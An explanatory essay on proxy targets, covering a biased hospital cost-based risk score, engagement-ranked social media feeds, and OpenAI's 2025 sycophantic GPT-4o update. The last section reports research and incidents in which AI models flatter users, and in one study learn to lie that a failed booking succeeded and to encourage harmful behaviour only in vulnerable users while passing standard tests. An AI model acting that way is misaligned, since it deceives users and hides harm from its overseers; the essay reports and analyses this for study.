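The algorithm did not decide enrolment alone, so doctors might have noticed that some patients were sicker than their scores indicated. Counting each patient once per year, 1.3% of the sample enrolled, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had kept the same enrolment rate at each score but chosen patients at random, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though the difference was not statistically significant in their own test.

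Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients to 26.9%. The patients chosen this way would also have accounted for 6.4% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. The patients who actually enrolled accounted for 3.3%, about the same as a random draw (3.4%).

These figures may be unfair to the doctors. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. And the system prompted doctors only about patients above the 55th percentile, so it gave them no reason to reconsider a sick person whose low past spending had produced a low score.

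Human review can change many more decisions when it covers the cases an algorithm turns down. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's essay, reports on a pilot in which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, used AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests.

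### Whether the programme was supposed to save money

The journal article did not name the algorithm, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It said the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care that doctors could address.

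The company was right about cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to find expensive patients in order to reduce spending. For the second group, cost may be the actual target. The hospital also had a financial interest in predicting cost, because its contracts with insurers made it bear some of the risk of high spending. If it had wanted only to forecast next year's bills, total cost would have been the right label.

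But the hospital was using the score to choose people for a programme, which can save money only by preventing costs. An expensive operation that a patient needs anyway offers no saving. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money mainly by preventing the emergencies that lead to very expensive treatment. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore have preferred the avoidable-cost label.

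In the label experiment, the avoidable-cost algorithm selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, against 18.7% for the total-cost algorithm, and it selected about 50% more Black patients. Even the algorithm trained to predict chronic conditions instead of cost came within half a percentage point of the total-cost algorithm on avoidable costs. So total cost was a poor target both for saving money through the programme and for finding the sickest patients.

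The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most is harder to test, and the audit did not test it. Someone with six well-managed conditions may gain less from a nurse's calls than someone with three untreated ones. If patients who have received too little care gain more than equally ill patients who have received plenty, the cost label did more damage than the audit suggests. But the undertreated patients could gain less if work or a lack of transport keeps them from the clinic and the programme does not help with either.

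None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Avoidable cost comes closest, but it includes emergencies that might have happened even with a nurse's help. To measure benefit, a hospital could offer places by lottery to patients with a wide range of scores and compare their later health with that of patients who missed out. It could then train a score to predict who would benefit. Until someone does this, the share of selected patients who would be Black under a correct algorithm remains unknown. The 26.7% figure is only the share produced by one defensible label.

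### Repairing the score

After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is good evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital.

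The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the model together. They kept the patients, the inputs and the training method, and replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They did this on stored data, so the result does not establish that any patient's health improved. They planned to put a better label into a later version of the product, but that does not confirm that hospitals received one.

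A hospital that can only train its model to predict cost can still improve which patients it selects by removing some of the inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 available inputs. The other left out past spending and demographic details and used only the remaining 128, which measured current health. For any number of places in the programme, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

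A model trained on a proxy, such as spending, can predict the true outcome, such as illness, better with less information, although this is unusual. Suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses, but one spent far more last year. That patient may have easier access to doctors, which will probably continue, so last year's spending helps to predict next year's. It is much less useful for predicting who will be ill. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Their proof applies to models that are linear in that input. Data on the true outcome are usually missing, so a developer often has to judge from knowledge of the field whether the condition on correlations holds.

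Researchers have also made label problems easier to look for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before building a full model. Its developers needed a sample of only 1,024 patients to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels.

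### What regulators have done since

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day after Scientific American reported the study's publication. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators called the results "unlawful in New York", regardless of intent.

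Federal rules followed more slowly. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating on grounds including race through "patient care decision support tools", according to *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But checking inputs is a poor way to find a bad label. This check would have flagged the cost score for using age and sex, and then confirmed that it did not use race.

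A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in 2025. In June 2026 HHS, the federal health department, confirmed that it would still enforce the protections against race discrimination. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) that the department has since stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it, as the cost score did. Section 1557 is a separate provision, so it is unclear how much the change will affect cases about biased tools.

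HHS is also withdrawing two requirements for predictive tools in certified health-record software. Since January 2025, developers have had to manage the risks of these tools and give users 31 pieces of information about each one, including what data they trained it on, how they validated it and its known risks. A rule completed in October 2026 removes both requirements from 28 December. The department's technology office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that compliance discouraged investment.

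Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read them but replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee such tools. Those staff could have learned from a vendor's validation details whether it had compared its risk score with illness or only with cost. From 2027, a hospital that wants this information will have to demand it in the purchase contract and again whenever the vendor updates the model.

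## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Most large social media platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, which means actions such as liking, commenting, sharing and watching. Engagement is the reward signal, and companies collect it automatically from everyone who opens the app. Unlike the hospital's risk score, which nobody gamed, this ranking can be influenced by people who see which posts do well and write more like them.

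A feed affects several groups with different goals. The company wants people to keep coming back and seeing advertisements. Users want a feed they are glad to have read. The wider public, including people who never open the app, wants feeds not to spread hostility or falsehoods. A feed that meets the company's goal can still fail its users, and one that users like can still harm the public.

### How predictions become a ranking

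For each post that a user might see, models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) used ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply to a tweet and whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

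Suppose either a friend's holiday photo or an insulting political post could appear at the top of someone's feed. A like has a weight of 1, and the company is deciding what weight to give a comment.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Political insult | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

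Raising the weight of a comment from 5 to 30 moves the insult above the photo, even though the user and the predictions stay the same. The switch happens at 12.5. A platform can check its predictions against what users later do, much as the hospital's vendor could compare predicted with actual cost. It can't check the weights this way because they reflect somebody's opinion of what a comment is worth.

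### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. That December the company decided to rebuild its News Feed around a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that he told product teams to stop focusing on helping people find relevant content and start helping them have more meaningful interactions. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it.

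Using internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook measured the success of the change in points. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The reported weights don't distinguish between a long, furious comment and a long, kind one.

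The change mostly worked for the company. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Yet when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. The surveys are evidence that the company's interests differed from its users'.

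Other internal research found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had moved it from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

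These people had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in half a year, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame the algorithm. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) also reported that NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, had found that articles on divisive topics had risen. None of this evidence includes a comparison group that kept the old feed, so it cannot establish how much of the anger the change caused. For example, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence.

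An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed much of this effect. If a party writes angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, users on the old ranking may see those posts too. The test compares the two groups of users, so it misses any harm that reaches both. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the parties' response is an adversarial failure, because they use Facebook's metric to pursue their own goals.

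### What Facebook changed and what it disputes

Facebook's data scientists focused on a part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that weakening this boost reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

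Facebook had introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric as a proxy for valuable time with other people. By 2020 the company was treating MSI as a guardrail metric, so a change that reduced harmful posts could be rejected because it also reduced MSI. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

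Facebook objected to the Journal's account of its motives. Clegg (2021), then the company's vice-president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations". In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said the purpose of the 2018 change was to improve people's experience. A spokesman, Andy Stone, added that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. His point is a fair reply to the claim that the algorithm divided society, but it does not address the narrower charge that the algorithm rewarded divisive posts.

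*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, one employee warned that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that choosing an emoji shows more interest than pressing the default button. Both points are reasonable, but a reaction that is rare overall can still be common on political posts and raise their ranking. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

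### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues studied whether users want what an engagement algorithm selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, recording the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about partisanship and hostility.

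Every participant rated tweets from both feeds, and the researchers randomised the order of the tweets, so differences between people cannot explain the results. However, the ratings measure reactions to single tweets, not the effect of using one feed for months.

The table gives the personalised feed's average difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations. Researchers often describe a difference of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

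| Rating | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
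| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the personalised feed overall, so the audit does not support the claim that engagement ranking gives people a worse feed. The company's interest and the user's diverged in politics, where people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose less than the newest ones. Earlier randomised experiments inside Twitter had found that the personalised feed makes people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their feeds for retention and contented people return. Readers instead felt more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety.

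The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats. The study also covers only two weeks, and the company may have changed its algorithm since.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring of each participant's roughly twenty tweets and broke ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the personalised feed, and more happiness.

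Hostility fell mainly because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. Users got more of what they wanted, but the public may not want people to see only their opponents' faults. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. All of these feeds drew on about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

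It is also unclear whether a more hostile feed changes what people believe. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during an election campaign, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's dislike of the other party, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. Participants in Milli and colleagues' Twitter study gave their opinions immediately after reading each tweet, so both results can be correct if the reaction fades.

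The Meta experiments are good evidence against a large effect on users' attitudes within three months. They are much weaker evidence about effects on political parties in Poland and Spain because, as in an ordinary A/B test, both groups of users had the same politicians.

### How more engagement can mean less value

People can spend more time on a feed that they do not especially want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty may refill it, although the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

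In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with an impulsive side and a considered side consumes one item after another. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, called the content's *moreishness*, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q. Items are worth v on average while it is interested, and nothing once it loses interest. Consuming an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

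The interested phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each adds v − W. The user then continues on impulse for an average of p/(1 − p) further items, and each one costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered side also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected value is negative. If W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average and gains half a unit from each.

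| Moreishness p | Average session length | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (never opens the app) | 0 |

As the platform chooses more moreish content, sessions grow steadily from 10 items to 15 while their value to the user falls to zero. Past that point, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always gives the user exactly zero value.

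Sessions of 15 items can also be a good sign. If p is zero and the content holds the user's considered interest for 15 items instead of ten, the value is 7.5. The average session length is the same in both cases, so an A/B test on session length would show the same gain for both changes.

Content can also become more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The value to the user then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and afterwards falls to zero while sessions keep getting longer. This is the same kind of overoptimisation as in the ten-unit example. A company that stopped at p = 0.5 would have served its users better than one that ignored engagement altogether.

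The model explains how a gap could arise but does not measure one. It also assumes that the user really wants what their considered side wants, and not everyone will agree that silly videos have no value once the planned half-hour is over. Kleinberg and colleagues offer some support for this assumption from outside the model, citing experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

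### The case for engagement

Platforms have good reasons to keep using engagement. They can measure it for every user and nearly every post, whereas few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Engagement also tracks the company's income. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020, and a feed can show advertisements only when people open it.

The risk of losing users gives a company some reason to serve them well. In a training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The potato-chip model partly supports this, since its users quit when the value they expect from the app turns negative. But a company that tracks only departures could keep users for years while giving them almost no value.

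Stated preferences also have biases. Participants in the Twitter audit favoured their own political side, and people may report the preferences they wish they had. Ratings of chatbot answers, another kind of stated preference, can favour agreeable answers. Ranking is also not always the cause of what people see. Milli and colleagues note that many people who watched extreme YouTube channels arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations.

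A platform could combine the two signals by surveying a small sample of users, finding out which kinds of engagement predict that people value a post, and giving weight only to those. Milli and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind, and another approach that treats people's decisions to come back as evidence of what they prefer on reflection. Both approaches still need a check that they serve the public interest, because users may value posts that are unfair to other people.

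### What companies have said in court

In August 2026, Instagram's top data scientist told a jury in Tennessee that the company's goal was more "sessions" by teenagers, not more time in the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that time in the app had also been rising. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions would be the better target because the user's considered side decides when to open the app. This reasoning is weaker if a notification prompts the visit.

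A federal trial in Oakland the same month produced evidence about how Meta (formerly Facebook), which owns Instagram, weighs its metrics against other goals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that a former Meta data scientist testified about a tool that reminds Instagram users to take a break. Hardly any teenagers had turned it on, and the witness said that core metrics were the reason Meta rejected a proposal to make it the default. Low use might mean that teenagers do not want reminders or that few people change a default. Switching the tool on for a random group would have helped to tell these explanations apart. This is one witness's account, and the case ended before the jury could weigh it.

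Meta settled with 51 attorneys general on 26 August for up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The court entered the judgment the same month, PPC Land (2026) reported. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Meta (2026) called on both companies to join, saying the protections would be fully effective only if they did.

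Under Meta's settlement, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, a block on the apps from midnight to 6am and no notifications at night or during school. They will not see like counts, and they can choose a non-personalised feed. These terms limit the effect an engagement-ranked feed can have on teenagers, but that feed remains the default. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, complained that the settlement addresses some of the effects of Meta's business model but not the model itself.

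The case may also discourage companies from measuring outcomes, because a company that never studies whether its feed harms people has no such research for a court to obtain. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research into the risks to minors. In Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst told the jury that the company should keep its user research private because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The settlement gives an independent auditor wide access to Meta's information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general, but the auditor checks whether Meta complies with the terms, not whether users are better off.

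## A ChatGPT update trained on users' approving ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up looks like a better training signal than a click on a social media post, because the user has chosen to approve the answer, while a click may mean only that the post was hard to ignore. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout.

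AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or flattery where a correction or an unwelcome opinion would serve the user better. OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described the training, the checks before launch and the decision to launch. Both are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and neither gives the reward weights or the test scores.

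### How several rewards become one

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals. These cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and in the simplest version the total reward is the weighted sum.

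In an invented example, a user plans to put their savings into a bakery and asks what ChatGPT thinks. ChatGPT could candidly warn that the rent is too high, or flatter the user by praising their courage. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6, but only 40% of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up, compared with 70% for the flattering one. OpenAI then considers two changes. One would make user approval 30% of the reward. The other would improve ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which would make the flattering answer more personal and raise its approval to 90%.

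| Version | Reward for candour | Reward for flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither change | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Better memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User approval only | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that candour still gets more reward than flattery. With both changes, flattery gets slightly more, and training starts to push the model towards it. Any new signal with a positive weight reduces the main signal's share of the total, even if nobody decides that the main signal should matter less.

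The update combined user feedback, memory, fresher data and other changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It called this an early assessment. It was less sure about memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases but not in general.

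Later evidence makes memory a more plausible cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages written to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic, so the figure may differ for real users.

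### What the checks before launch showed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. One was *offline evaluation*, which runs a model on fixed sets of prompts, in this case covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of these evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

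In the *spot checks*, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the fault, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI could block a launch over the results of its *safety tests*, but these mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI does not mention the update failing any of them. A model that told an ordinary user to quit a good job would probably have passed. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress, not to block releases.

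Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were now also a reward signal, so they were no longer an independent measure of the outcome.

OpenAI therefore had good scores and contented users, but a few testers felt vaguely uneasy. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The testers' informal judgement was the better guide here, probably because people who read whole conversations can react to a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

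This launch is famous because it went wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked an update that turned out to be harmless, so the case doesn't show that expert impressions are usually more reliable than metrics. But an objection from several experienced testers takes little work to investigate. OpenAI could have asked them for the conversations that bothered them and read a few hundred similar ones before deciding whether to launch.

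### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation, because this didn't require retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

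Users had noticed too and shared examples online. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, said his favourite came from a Reddit user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT reportedly called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from instructions rather than training.

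The A/B test may have missed all this because it recorded reactions to single answers. A user who enjoys one compliment begins to distrust the praise after getting it for every idea. This fits OpenAI's explanation that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The test users may also have liked other changes in the update.

### Why people approve of bad advice

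*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that every writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with an approving or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

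After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the disapproving chatbot's group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the approving chatbot's group. Thumbs-up feedback would have recorded that people rated the approving chatbot's answers higher, but not that fewer of them apologised.

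These experiments compare two extremes. Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in their preprint that they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people might prefer a balanced adviser to either chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

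The preprint also shows that GPT-4o was sycophantic before the April update. The flattering replies in the imagined disputes came from a version released in November 2024, so restoring an earlier model reduced the sycophancy but probably did not remove it.

### What happens when a model trains on ratings

None of these experiments trained a model on approval, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues had done so five months before the ChatGPT update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small Meta model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

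In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

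Williams and colleagues then made the second setting more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rated sensibly. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test that averaged over all users would also have missed the problem, because 98% of them were still getting good advice.

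The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by bringing up the weather.

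The researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users, and the models are small and old by today's standards. The study therefore shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens with real customers. Williams and colleagues also mostly used ratings alone, while OpenAI combined them with other signals.

### Evidence that flattery has a ceiling

More recent studies suggest that users do not want unlimited flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with its default behaviour and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. After a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9%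 for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four chatbots. Their satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the default. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default. In a separate test, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions. Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the accurate version contradicted them. If they disliked the manner, a more tactful model could be both accurate and popular.

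In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they didn't, probably because its answers still contained useful information. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Across 102 other models, sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

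On this evidence, users most approve of assistants that agree with them about as much as current ones do. If so, training on ratings would seldom produce endless flattery, but it would still penalise a model for becoming more candid than users are used to. The two studies measured reactions to short conversations about policy, emails and economic choices, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, where people have more reason to want to hear that they were right.

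Who gives the ratings also seems to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined three collections of human judgements used to train or rank chatbots. In all three, people more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this agreement was harmless because the user was right. The collections differed most on moral questions where the user's claim was wrong. The more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It had a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, which was built to study diverse values and uses annotators recruited in five countries. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, like Chatbot Arena's votes, come from members of the public judging answers to their own questions.

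### Whether to use thumbs ratings at all

Some critics think OpenAI should not have included the ratings in the reward at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called including thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly the company's interim chief executive in 2023, said that a model trained on users' reactions may learn to manipulate the users, whereas one trained on mathematics problems may learn to cheat at mathematics, which does limited damage.

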